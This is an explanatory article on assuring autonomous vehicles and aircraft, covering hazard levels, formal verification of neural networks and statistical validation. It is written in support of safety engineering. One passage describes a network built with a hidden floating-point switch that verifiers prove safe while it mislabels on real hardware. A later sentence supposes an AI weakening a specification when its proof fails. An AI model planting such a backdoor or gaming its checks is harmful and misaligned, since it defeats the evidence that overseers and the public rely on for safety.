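# Verification, validation and certification of autonomous cyber-physical systems

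## Autonomous cyber-physical systems and what it means to assure them

An autonomous cyber-physical system is a machine whose software senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on the physical world without a person approving each action. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones and aircraft that land themselves. The term "cyber-physical" means that computation and motion form one system, so the program's output can be a turn of the steering wheel. Before anyone puts such a machine into use, someone has to judge whether it is safe and secure enough. That person needs assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property.

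A machine can run unattended without being autonomous in this sense. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) classes thermostats and lifts as "automated" because they pursue very simple goals by fixed rules. An autonomous system has to interpret a changing scene and choose between goals that may conflict. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) notes that the boundary is gradual. For example, a robot may plan its own path while a remote operator still picks the destination.

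The example from here on is an invented driverless shuttle bus that carries twelve passengers round a three-kilometre loop in a town centre, at up to 25 km/h. It has cameras, a satellite receiver and a lidar, which measures distances by timing laser pulses. A neural network finds the pedestrians and vehicles in the camera and lidar data. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, as in an ordinary program.

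### From a wrong label to a collision

The shuttle's software runs in a loop. It reads the sensors and estimates what each object is, where it is, how fast it is moving and where it will be in a few seconds. It weighs the need to avoid a collision against the timetable, plans a path and a speed, and sends commands to the brakes, motor and steering. Sifakis and Harel suggest a cycle on the order of a tenth of a second for safe driving. Each stage uses the output of the one before it, so an early mistake carries through to the commands.

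A labelling error that lasts one second can cause a collision. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers about 7 metres a second. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, to protect its standing passengers, it needs about 8 metres to stop. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the lane 12 metres ahead. If the network labels her correctly within one cycle, the shuttle stops about 3 metres short of her. If the network labels her a harmless shadow for ten cycles, or one second, the shuttle has only 5 metres left when it begins to brake, and it hits her at roughly 15 km/h.

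On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the car's radar detected her about six seconds before impact and the lidar soon after. But the software could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. For five seconds, its label for her alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Whenever the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car.

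WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* recounts that the Uber's system in Tempe identified a bicycle moving into its path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. The car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph, a speed at which it travels about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the human operator, who had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. This should worry anyone who plans to run a shuttle without an operator, because the operator who failed in Tempe was the last safeguard.

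### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification, and validation means showing that both the specification and the system fit their real use and surroundings. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, describe validity as whether one "builds the right system". The US Federal Aviation Administration uses the same two terms in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the equipment of large aircraft. Under this guidance, developers validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them.

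A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the shuttle's specification requires it to stop at least two metres short of any obstacle in the lane and stay there until the lane is clear. The engineers run thousands of trials with dummies, parked cars and moving lorries, and the shuttle passes every one. Then a lorry begins reversing across the road into a delivery alley. Its driver sees the shuttle coming, assumes it will hang back as a bus driver would, and keeps reversing. The shuttle stops two metres away, as specified, and stays there while the lorry backs into it. More trials against the same clause would not have exposed the problem, because the shuttle did what the clause required. The engineers have to write a better clause, perhaps one requiring a wider gap behind reversing vehicles, and then verify the shuttle against it.

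The example is partly real. In Las Vegas in November 2017, a reversing truck hit an autonomous shuttle made by the French firm Navya. Land Line's *Safety board blames trucker, self-driving shuttle attendant for crash* quotes the investigators' probable cause as the truck driver's backing into an alley and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. The investigators also faulted the attendant on board. The Tempe crash involved the same kind of gap. The NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, and a car can pass every check against a specification that omits them.

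Certification is the formal judgement, by an authority or under its rules, that the evidence is enough to allow use. Developers often present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Fisher and colleagues call certification a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A certificate records what an independent body concluded from the evidence and adds no new evidence.

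### Hazards, operating conditions and assurance levels

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as the shuttle moving towards a person it has not detected. The person may still step back and avoid harm. The likelihood of a hazard depends heavily on the conditions, so developers state an operational design domain, which specifies the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is meant to work. For the shuttle this might be the mapped loop, in daylight, without snow or dense fog, at no more than 25 km/h. Evidence from inside the domain does not apply outside it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the FAA treats any behaviour of a trained model as unintended if the inputs come from outside its domain.

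In aviation, the amount of evidence required depends on an assurance level, which is based on how severe a failure would be. The FAA sorts failures into five classes and sets a tolerable frequency for each. DO-178C, the main guidance document for aircraft software, has matching levels from A to E, as SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains.

| Class of failure | Typical effect on people | Highest tolerable probability per flight hour | Software level |
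|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure looks like the product of deep analysis, but it came from a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s, which the FAA retells in an appendix. The British authority took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours. It guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Then, because adding up every possible catastrophe was impractical, it assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways of failing catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

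10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA has kept the number because aircraft built to it have turned out acceptably safe in service. It also warns against relying on the number alone. In general, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a low calculated probability is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Nobody could verify the number just by flying aircraft and counting failures, because a fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to log a billion hours.

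Software fits this scheme awkwardly. Engineers can measure how quickly a pump wears out, but a programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever a particular input triggers it. For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. Rapita Systems, a software verification company, counts 62 objectives in DO-178C at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A. The number that someone other than the original developer must check rises faster, from 8 to 21 to 33, so Level A differs from Level B mainly in requiring more independent checks.

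Cars have their own scheme under ISO 26262, which runs in the opposite order, from ASIL A as the lowest level to ASIL D as the highest (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*). The shuttle is a road vehicle, so its builders would use this scheme. On the aviation scale, its pedestrian detector would be Level A, because one failure at a busy crossing could kill several people, and the screen that shows passengers the next stop would be Level E.

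### Safety and security

Safety concerns accidents and faults, such as a worn brake, a coding error or fog, while security concerns deliberate attacks. Aviation has traditionally handled the two in separate documents, and the FAA's guidance on system safety expressly excludes sabotage from the external events it covers.

There is a mathematical reason for treating random faults and deliberate attacks separately. Suppose a random fault blinds the shuttle's cameras once in 100,000 hours, and another blinds its lidar equally rarely. If the faults are independent, the chance of both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion, which is well within the target. An attacker who dazzles both sensors at once gives the two failures a common cause, so this multiplication no longer applies, and there is no established rate to look up for deliberate attacks.

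Safety and security are hard to keep separate in a physical autonomous system. Ranjbar and colleagues cite the remote attack on an unaltered 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which gave the attackers control of critical functions of the car. They also describe an attack that requires no break-in, in which doctored road signs lead the vehicle to make a dangerous decision. A forged message in an office may lead to the loss of money or data, but in the shuttle it can move several tonnes of metal, with no driver there to notice that something is wrong. Encrypting and authenticating the messages inside a vehicle also takes processor time, which on a small processor can make a braking command miss its deadline, so a team that tightens security has to check safety again afterwards.

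### Why classical software assurance does not fit learned components

The DO-178 series goes back to 1982, and a joint committee of American and European standards bodies finished the current version, DO-178C, in 2011 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). Under the standard, engineers start from what the system must do, write high-level requirements for the software, refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, write the code, and test it. They record links in both directions, so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any line of code back to the reason it exists. Then they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that ran during the tests. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for.

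A learned component has no complete written requirements at the top of the chain. Nobody can write down in "shall" sentences what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so the shuttle's engineers collect labelled pictures instead. Cheng and colleagues call this an implicit specification, meaning that much of what the network should do is recorded only in the data. If the pictures include hardly any wheelchair users, the requirement to detect them is in effect missing, and a reviewer could read every project document without noticing.

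Traceability also fails at a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's behaviour. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that tracing individual weights to the functions they serve is practically impossible. They also argue that storing the weights as settings in a separate data file, which DO-178C allows software to read, would not avoid the problem, because developers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. That is practical for a small table but, in their judgement, impossible for a large network.

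Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A network's code is mostly a few loops that multiply and add, so nearly any input runs all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input reached 100 per cent code coverage. In the experiments of *DeepXplore* (2017), a method for testing neural networks automatically, ten random inputs covered all the code of every network tested but activated at most 34 per cent of any network's neurons.

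The strictest coverage measure in DO-178C, modified condition/decision coverage, requires testers to show that each condition in a branch of the code can change the outcome by itself. A network whose neurons apply a smooth function has no branches, so one test is enough. But many networks use a function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Every neuron then contains an if-then-else, so the number of branch combinations doubles with each neuron, and forty neurons give 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. Cheng and colleagues call the measure intractable for these networks. This seems too strong, since the measure requires each branch to go both ways, not every combination of branches. Programmers also often write ReLU once and reuse it for every neuron, in which case a single input can cover both branches. But Cheng and colleagues' broader complaint holds,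 because a perfect score on this measure is no evidence that the shuttle can recognise a child behind a parked car.

None of this bars learned components from aircraft altogether. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a network can meet every DO-178C objective at Level D. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D, so the missing links do not prevent compliance. This route is legitimate, but it works because Level D demands so little. The FAA has already agreed on a means of compliance for one such function, a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore it. There is no settled path for the more demanding levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator, EASA, will at first refuse learned components at Levels A and B, and that the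 industry's planned standard for machine learning, ED-324, covers only Levels C and D. They expected the standard in mid-2026, but *WG-114*, the web page of the EUROCAE working group developing it, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

A pedestrian detector at the equivalent of Level A therefore needs other kinds of evidence, including evidence of three properties that the classical chain did not have to establish for a learned component. Integrity means that people can trust data, signals or a system to be correct and unaltered, or are warned in time when they cannot. If the shuttle's satellite position drifts by ten metres, for example, an alarm should come before the steering acts on the error. Adversarial resilience is the ability to resist hostile inputs such as a doctored sign, to limit the harm when resistance fails, and to recover. Interpretability,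 which regulators usually call explainability, is the degree to which people can understand why a system produces its outputs. An engineer who cannot trace a weight to a requirement still needs a way to find out why the network mistook a woman on foot for a bicycle.

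## Verification: proving that a learned controller meets its specification

Testing a network on a million pictures does not guarantee what it will do with the next one. A mathematical proof can guarantee that the network's output is acceptable for every input in a stated set, including untested ones. The task is always to determine whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For the shuttle, X might contain every situation with an obstacle less than 12 metres ahead, and Y every output that applies the brakes.

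A verifier is a program that answers such questions. It searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. A counterexample refutes the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, the property holds. Often it runs out of time before doing either, and the question stays open. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property.

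### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 1.5. (The formula is a roundabout way of writing the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. Nobody could spot such a shortcut in a network with thousands of neurons, so ignore it here.)

The simplest method is bound propagation, which pushes the whole range of x through the network one operation at a time. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is correct but too loose to decide whether y stays below 1.5. For y to reach 2, the first neuron would need x = 1 while the second needed x = −1, and the method doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x.

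Branch and bound gets round this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately:

- If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is exactly 0, so y is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is exactly 0 and ReLU(−x) is between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1.

Every x falls into one of the two cases, so the property holds.

Tighter bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both neurons gives

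y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The lines, unlike the plain ranges, still depend on x, so the two x terms cancel. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up from layer to layer, so the best current verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting and split only where the bounds are too loose.

Splitting is the expensive part, because the cases can double with every neuron. For 300 neurons the worst case is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

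### ACAS Xu and the Reluplex study

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses an intruding aircraft's distance, angle, heading and speed, and its own aircraft's speed, to issue one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons.

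Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network's inputs vary continuously, so some points always remain untested. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) designed *Reluplex* to cover those points too. They showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a neuron into two cases only after five repairs. It also tightens the bounds on the neurons' values as it runs. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, these bounds often determined which case applied to the rest.

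They tried ten properties:

| Property | Requirement | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved on 41, out of time on 4 |
| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never ranks as the worst advice | 36 | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 |
| 3 and 4 | Never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder directly ahead | 42 each | Proved on all |
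| 5 | "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
| 6, 9 and 10 | Consistent advice in one region of the input space | 1 each | Proved |
| 7 | No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Out of time |
| 8 | With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

The two refuted properties led to opposite conclusions. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to imitate, and the remedy was to retrain the network. For property 2, the researchers decided that the networks were fine and the requirement was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The verifier's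 counterexamples were correct in both cases, but people had to judge whether to change the network or the specification.

### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The 41 proofs of property 1 took nearly 110 hours of computing in 2017. Verifiers have since become far faster, partly because they now run on graphics processors. The yearly VNN-COMP competition, held since 2020, gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The winner, α,β-CROWN, typically needed less than three seconds. Across the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent.

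| Task | Size | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | 62 of 62 |
| Image labelling with VGG16 | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified object detector | images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 of 72 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45, all refuted |
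| Image labelling with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |

The 94 per cent figure needs careful interpretation. Almost a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and the winner answered all of these questions. On the other hand, some image tasks exclude the cases that a basic method could already prove, so their scores understate what the tools can do.

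Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest of the small transformers, yet the winner solved every question about it. Some of those questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided. Transformers, the architecture behind most large AI models, contain more kinds of curved operation than a ReLU network, and straight lines approximate these operations poorly.

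For the shuttle's builders, the traffic-sign result is the most worrying. The tools had to determine whether small changes to the pixels could alter how the network classified a sign. The winning tool found such a change in 36 cases, and no tool proved for any sign that no such change existed.

### From one decision to a whole journey

These properties all concern a single run of a network, and researchers call them open-loop. A vehicle's network runs repeatedly, and each command changes what the sensors pick up next. Closed-loop reachability accounts for this. Engineers start with a set of possible states, such as every position within a metre of the lane's centre. A verifier bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in that set. Engineers then use the equations of motion to compute from those commands a set containing every state the vehicle could be in one step later, and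 the process repeats. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the period the calculation covers. If the sets also stop changing, it is safe from then on as well.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) ran this kind of analysis backwards on the ACAS Xu networks. They started from every near-collision, meaning a horizontal gap under 500 feet with no vertical separation, and worked out second by second which earlier states could have led there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. Their assumptions favored the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Whenever they could not prove safety, they made the grid finer, and they eventually found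 encounters in which the original system, without any rounding, also has collisions. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

Properties 3 and 4 held on every network the Reluplex team checked. But a network that always orders a turn when an intruder is directly ahead can still order it too late or change its advice halfway through.

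A closed-loop proof can also work by induction, which avoids following the sets through time. Engineers train an extra network, called a safety certificate, that marks some states as safe. They then prove that no marked state breaks a safety rule and that the controller's next move from any marked state leads to another marked state. A vehicle that starts in a marked state therefore never leaves the marked region. Once the engineers build the equations of motion into the network, both proofs become ordinary questions about inputs and outputs. VNN-COMP 2026 had 12 such questions, about control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved them all, and the certificate turned out to be faulty in half of them.

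### TaxiNet and the trouble with pixels

ACAS Xu receives distances and angles, so its engineers can write down X as a few ranges of numbers, whereas the shuttle receives pictures. The best-studied camera-based controller is TaxiNet, a network that steers a taxiing Cessna 208B using a camera on its right wing. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off, and a simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

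Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, wanted to prove that a neural network controller keeps an aircraft on the runway. The network's images have only 8 × 16 pixels, but that is still too many for a method that divides the inputs into cells. Cutting each pixel's range in half would give 2¹²⁸ cells, more than 10³⁸. The deeper problem, which a faster computer would not solve, is that nobody can write down which grids of 128 grey values are pictures of a runway.

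They replaced the camera with a second network, a generator, trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as the visibility of the centreline dashes, and produces a matching image. The generator and the controller, joined end to end, form one network with four inputs, and X becomes a range for each input.

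The analysis then divides the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. In one cell, for example, the aircraft is 2.00 to 2.17 metres off centre and points 4.0 to 4.5 degrees outwards. At 5 metres a second, its distance from the centre one second later is between 2.00 + 5 sin 4.0° and 2.17 + 5 sin 4.5°, or 2.35 to 2.56 metres. That range is wider than a cell, so the analysis must count at least two cells as reachable, including corners that the aircraft could never get to. Counting these corners makes the analysis cautious, so it may fail a safe cell but will not pass an unsafe one.

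The analysis showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the 20-metre-wide runway with a heading error under 10 degrees would settle near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. It was inconclusive for aircraft that started near the edge and pointed outwards. A more precise analysis can shrink these regions. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analysed two control steps together and proved a taxiing case safe where step-by-step methods had failed.

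The guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and their co-authors measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one the generator could produce. This check revealed that one version of the generator had learned to produce only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered much of the runway. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after early results showed odd-looking images at the extremes. They report that this barely affected the coverage, but a team could easily adjust X in the same way until the proof succeeds. All the images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and the team left other weather and times of day for later work.

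The calculation is no longer the obstacle. VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 questions built from TaxiNet and its generator, and nine tools solved all of them. Modelling the images is still a problem. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports no established way to describe mathematically the range of real images that a system might meet.

A generator for the shuttle would have to produce images of pedestrians with umbrellas, pushchairs and wheelchairs, in rain and against a low sun. Any kind of pedestrian missing from its training images would also be missing from X, so the proof would not cover them. The generator therefore only moves the implicit specification into another set of training data.

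Many verification studies avoid the issue by verifying only local robustness. They take one photograph with a known label and define X as every image that differs from it by at most, say, 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. This definition is precise but covers very little. Two frames of the same woman, filmed a tenth of a second apart, usually differ by far more. Statistical certificates extend the idea to larger networks, but with a small chance of error.

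### From a proof to a safe vehicle

Suppose the shuttle's engineers have a proof. To conclude that the shuttle will not hit anyone in the way the proof is meant to rule out, they need four premises:

1. The property holds for the network.
2. The property captures the hazard.
3. The code in the vehicle matches the mathematical model.
4. The surroundings behave as the proof assumes.

A verifier supports the premise that the property holds, but verifiers are programs with bugs of their own. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers judged wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. The winner gave one, in a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

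Wrong claims of proof can also go unnoticed. On the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the winner proved only 123. ACT may be right, but the organisers of that task had filtered out the cases with known counterexamples, so a broken tool that always answered "proved" would also have got full marks. The organisers warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a cautious engineer would run two independently written verifiers.

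**The property captures the hazard.** This looks like the weakest of the four. The reversing lorry and the ACAS Xu collisions both show that a sensible property can hold while the danger remains. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) that people expect a human driver to do something "reasonable", and that reasonable behaviour is very hard to write down as requirements. Even a rule such as stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian covers how the system perceives a pedestrian, what it decides and how it carries out the decision. Engineers may be able to verify each part in its own terms and still have trouble combining the results into one claim about the vehicle. Existing regulations offer limited help. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not possible to turn written standards into formal specifications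 that a tool could check.

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, so the code may not match the model that was verified. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the answer is 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, which can change from run to run on parallel hardware.

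Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack by hiding a sum like the one above in a network as a switch. In exact arithmetic the sum equals 1 and the network behaves well, so a verifier proves it safe. On a chip that computes 0, the switch flips and the network gives wrong labels. All the verifiers they tested failed to catch such networks. Higher precision would not help, because the verifier would only describe the exact model more accurately.

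Someone has to build such a network on purpose. In an ordinary network the rounding errors are usually tiny, so engineers can leave a margin, for example by proving that y is at most 1.4 when the limit is 1.5. But some properties leave no room for a margin. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but does in places when computed in 32 bits. A proof that the shuttle never brakes less as an obstacle gets closer could fail for that reason. Engineers can try to verify the actual code instead, but general software verifiers have had mixed results. Szász and his co-authors suggest that fixed-point arithmetic is more promising, because its rounding errors have known limits.

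**The surroundings behave as assumed.** Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight. A proof about the shuttle would have to assume how well it brakes. In the earlier example, the shuttle stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead. If wet leaves reduce its braking from 3 to 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows from 8 metres to 12. The shuttle also travels 0.7 metres in the tenth of a second before braking starts, so it hits the pedestrian at about 6 km/h. The proof would still be valid, but only for a dry road. A monitor can check some assumptions during the journey and hand control to a simpler, trusted program if an assumption fails.

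The conclusion depends on all four premises being true, so doubts about them add up. If the engineers are 95 per cent sure of each premise, they can be only about 80 per cent sure of the conclusion. A better verifier increases confidence in the first premise but not in the other three.

### Large models and AI-written proofs

Some developers now want to control vehicles and robots with vision-language-action models, which are very large networks, often with billions of parameters, that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that applying formal verification directly to such models runs into severe problems of scale and specification. The results of VNN-COMP 2026 are consistent with this conclusion. The largest network in the competition had 138 million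 parameters, and the winner left unsolved 77 of the 200 questions about transformers with at most 76,000 parameters.

Scale may turn out to be an easier problem than specification. In another part of the competition, the networks had up to 68 million parameters, and some were vision transformers, but each had only five inputs because it contained its own image generator. The two best tools solved 20 of those 21 questions, so verifying large networks can be feasible when X is small and simple. For an instruction such as "drop the passengers somewhere safe near the library", there is no small and simple X, and nobody has a formal definition of Y.

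Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the large model away from direct control and proving properties of the smaller parts around it. In the shuttle, the model would turn the camera images into an explicit list of objects, each with a position and a measure of uncertainty. A separate planner would use that list to choose the speed. Engineers could then prove that the planner always brakes for a listed pedestrian within 12 metres, because the property involves only a few numbers. This seems the most practical approach at present, but they would still have no proof that a pedestrian on the road is on the list. In Tempe, the failure began when the software repeatedly misclassified a pedestrian.

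AI is reducing the effort that proving takes. The runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026 was vibecheck, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 questions, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track. AI systems can also write proofs in a formal language that a small, trusted program checks line by line. The program rejects any faulty step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. If such AI-written proofs accompanied a verifier's answers, they would greatly strengthen the first premise. They could also help with the third if they covered the code that actually runs.

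The specification is harder to hand over to an AI than the proof. Zheng and colleagues expect AI models to be useful for drafting requirements from ordinary documents and for pointing out missing assumptions. They also insist that engineers check the drafts for consistency, trace them to the system's requirements and compare them with the system's observed behaviour. A proof checker can confirm only that a proof matches its specification, not that the specification matches what people want. For example, an AI could correctly prove that the shuttle stops two metres from a reversing lorry and stays there, even though the lorry could then hit it. An AI that drafts both the specification and the proof could also respond to a failed proof by weakening the specification, so someone else should approve every change to the specification.

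Fast proofs may still help people write better specifications by exposing bad ones sooner. It became clear that property 2 of ACAS Xu was a poor requirement only after a verifier found counterexamples. If a check takes two seconds rather than several hours, the shuttle's engineers can try a clause about reversing vehicles, look at the situations that break it, and rewrite it several times in a morning.

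## Validation: evidence from tests, simulation and operation

A proof about the shuttle holds only for the surroundings its engineers described. To check whether these are the right ones, they have to try the shuttle in the real town centre, or in something close to it. The obvious method is to let it drive and count the accidents, but serious accidents are rare even with human drivers, so it takes an enormous amount of driving to learn anything from their absence.

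### How many miles without a death

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher.

Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers. The chance of a death in any one mile is then 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the chance of n miles in a row without one is (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for n gives

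n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Deadlier cars would be even less likely to get that far. So if a fleet does cover 275 million miles without a death, either it is at least as safe as human drivers or it has had the kind of luck that comes at most one time in twenty. (This is not the same as a 95 per cent probability that the cars are safe, which would also depend on how plausible their safety was beforehand.)

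A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years, while the shuttle alone, running its loop nonstop at top speed, would need about 2,000 years.

The figure of 275 million miles is also a best case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that cars 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a fleet can demonstrate a low injury rate much sooner, in as little as 3.9 million miles if it injures no one.

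### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, had already made a more general argument. They imagined an observer who has no opinion about a system's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence, the observer should then put the probability of another t hours without failure at

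t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To establish an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, roughly the requirement for the most critical functions in aviation, an observer would first have to watch the system run for a billion hours without failure.

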